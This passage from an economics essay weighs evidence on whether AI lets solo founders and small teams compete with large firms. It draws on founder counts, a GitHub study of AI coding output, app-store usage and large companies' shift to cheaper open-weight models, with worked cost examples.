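Among everyone who tried, solo founders and teams were equally productive per person, and a company with a team was five times as likely to succeed. A magazine that interviewed only the winners would wrongly conclude that solo founders were five times as productive.

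Counting new companies partly avoids this problem, because the count includes companies that will later fail. Carta, which manages share ownership for start-ups, reported that solo founders started about 36% of the new companies on its service in the first half of 2025, up from about 24% in 2019. AI is a plausible reason for the rise, but the comparison begins three years before ChatGPT, and a weak investment market could also have led people to start alone. Solo founders may also have employees. The figures are modest evidence that more people think they can manage alone, but they don't show whether those people are right.

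Revenue per employee is also misleading because it leaves out the cost of the AI that replaces employees. According to The Next Web, Telnyx runs 1,400 AI agents, and its chief executive, David Casem, said that paying for them by use would have cost "like 100 grand per day". That is about $36 million a year, enough to pay 180 people $200,000 each. A company with ten employees and $50 million in revenue makes $5 million per employee, but an AI bill that size would leave it with $14 million, or a still impressive $1.4 million per employee.

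Telnyx avoided the bill by rebuilding its system around cheaper models. Anthropic's Fable plans the work, open-weight models do most of it, and OpenAI's Sol reviews the results.

### From more code to more customers

The best evidence on whether extra work turns into success comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They made this comparison at each stage from writing a line of code to releasing a program.

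| Measure of output | Level with all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at every step between writing code and releasing it. Developers using everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Some of the extra code may be padding, but Demirer and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that people still have to do the later work, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

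They estimate how well AI's output can replace human effort with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and higher numbers mean that one can more easily make up for a shortage of the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version of their model, with C for the amount of AI-written code and H for the human effort that follows, output is

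(½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The halves are illustrative, and the power of 3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25. One unit each of code and human effort gives one unit of output. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both inputs doubles the output.

It isn't clear whether this bottleneck hurts small teams more than large ones. A large company can hire more reviewers, while a founder working alone has limited time. But the founder can release a program without anyone's approval, while a large company may need its lawyers and security staff to agree. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, which is mildly encouraging for people who program in their spare time.

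A release also has to find users. The researchers looked at four places that distribute software (Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge). New apps have become more common since the middle of 2025, especially in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But in all four places, total use of new apps in their first three months stayed flat, and a larger share of them never gained even a modest number of users. If the number of new apps rises by half and their total use stays the same, the average new app gets a third less use.

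This is about as close as the study comes to testing whether small teams are gaining on large firms. If small teams were taking many customers from established products, new apps as a group would probably attract more use than before, and they don't. But the test is indirect. Large companies release new apps too, and a good app from a small team may need more than three months to spread. The figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves. If a dentist has AI write a booking system and stops paying a large software company for one, that company loses a customer, but no new app appears in any app store.

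The flat totals could mean that the additional apps are bad, or that people are slow to discover good ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. The difference matters for small teams because better models might fix bad apps, but more apps would make discovery harder. Discovery is less of a problem for an established firm because it can advertise a new product to its existing customers.

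Other markets show a similar increase in supply. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. They also cite Goldberg and Lam, who found that an increase in supply on a stock-image marketplace crowded out existing sellers. This is direct evidence that newcomers can displace incumbents, but many sellers of stock images are individual artists, so one small producer may have replaced another.

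The GitHub study wasn't randomised, and people who take up AI tools may have been about to get busier anyway. The study tried to account for this by matching developers on their recent activity and by checking that tools without AI had no such effect. There are few trials of the newer tools, and their results conflict. In one from 2025, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, although they used much older models than today's. Even if the table overstates the extra code, the conclusion would be no more favourable to small teams, because there would be less new software to sell.

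### Large companies use the same cheap models

In the 2010s, AI mostly seems to have helped large companies grow larger. Tania Babina and colleagues used employees' CVs to measure how much American companies were investing in AI. Companies that invested more grew faster, mainly by developing new products. This growth was concentrated among larger companies, and industries that invested more in AI became more dominated by a few firms. At that time a company had to hire scarce specialists and train models on its own data. A small firm can now rent a model in minutes, so the finding is better evidence about that period than about today. It still shows that a technology can spread through the economy while its benefits go mainly to firms that were already large.

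Large companies are also turning to open-weight models, although small firms might expect the most help from them. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. That figure presumably covers spending on AI, not engineers' salaries. The German software company SAP has replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with open-weight ones. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

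Companies can use different models for different jobs. AT&T's developers use the most advanced models to write code and cheaper open ones for simpler jobs such as summarising it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Tech companies move to open AI models* reports that after AT&T began using software to send each request to a suitable model, the cost of some advanced tasks fell by as much as 56% and the quality by 2%. If a company sends 80% of its work to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill falls by 72%, provided the cheaper model doesn't need more attempts.

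Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes start-ups doing the same. They may save as large a share of their spending as Revolut, but switching has a fixed cost. Suppose that each engineer uses $1,000 of AI a month, that open models cost 90% less, and that testing and securing the new system costs $100,000. A company with 2,000 engineers saves $1.8 million a month and recovers the cost in two days. A company with two engineers saves $1,800 a month and needs more than four years. Many start-ups reduce this disadvantage by using hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Featherless, which run the models for many customers at once, instead of their own machines.

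The shift toward open models is real but easy to exaggerate. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that provide access to open models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Yet in the same month, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by text processed.

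Both can be true, because OpenRouter's customers shop around and cheap models have a much smaller share of spending than of use. If open models did half the work at a tenth of the price, they would receive only 9% of the money. Ramp's measure also misses companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, which some large companies can afford to do.

This evidence supports part of the claim that corporations are losing power, though it doesn't suggest that small firms are gaining on large ones. The companies that supply the best-known models have less freedom to set prices, and The Next Web reports that AI labs are paying their customers to stay. In July 2026, a group of companies that included Microsoft and Palantir argued in an open letter that open weights strengthen competition and keep AI's gains "broadly shared". Microsoft and Palantir are large themselves, and cheaper models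 would benefit them as customers.

In the earlier example of the games market, AI suppliers took a quarter of everyone's revenue. If cheap open models cut that share to 5%, the studios keep $38 million instead of $30 million and the publisher keeps $57 million instead of $45 million. Both keep 27% more. The suppliers lose $20 million, of which $12 million goes to the publisher.
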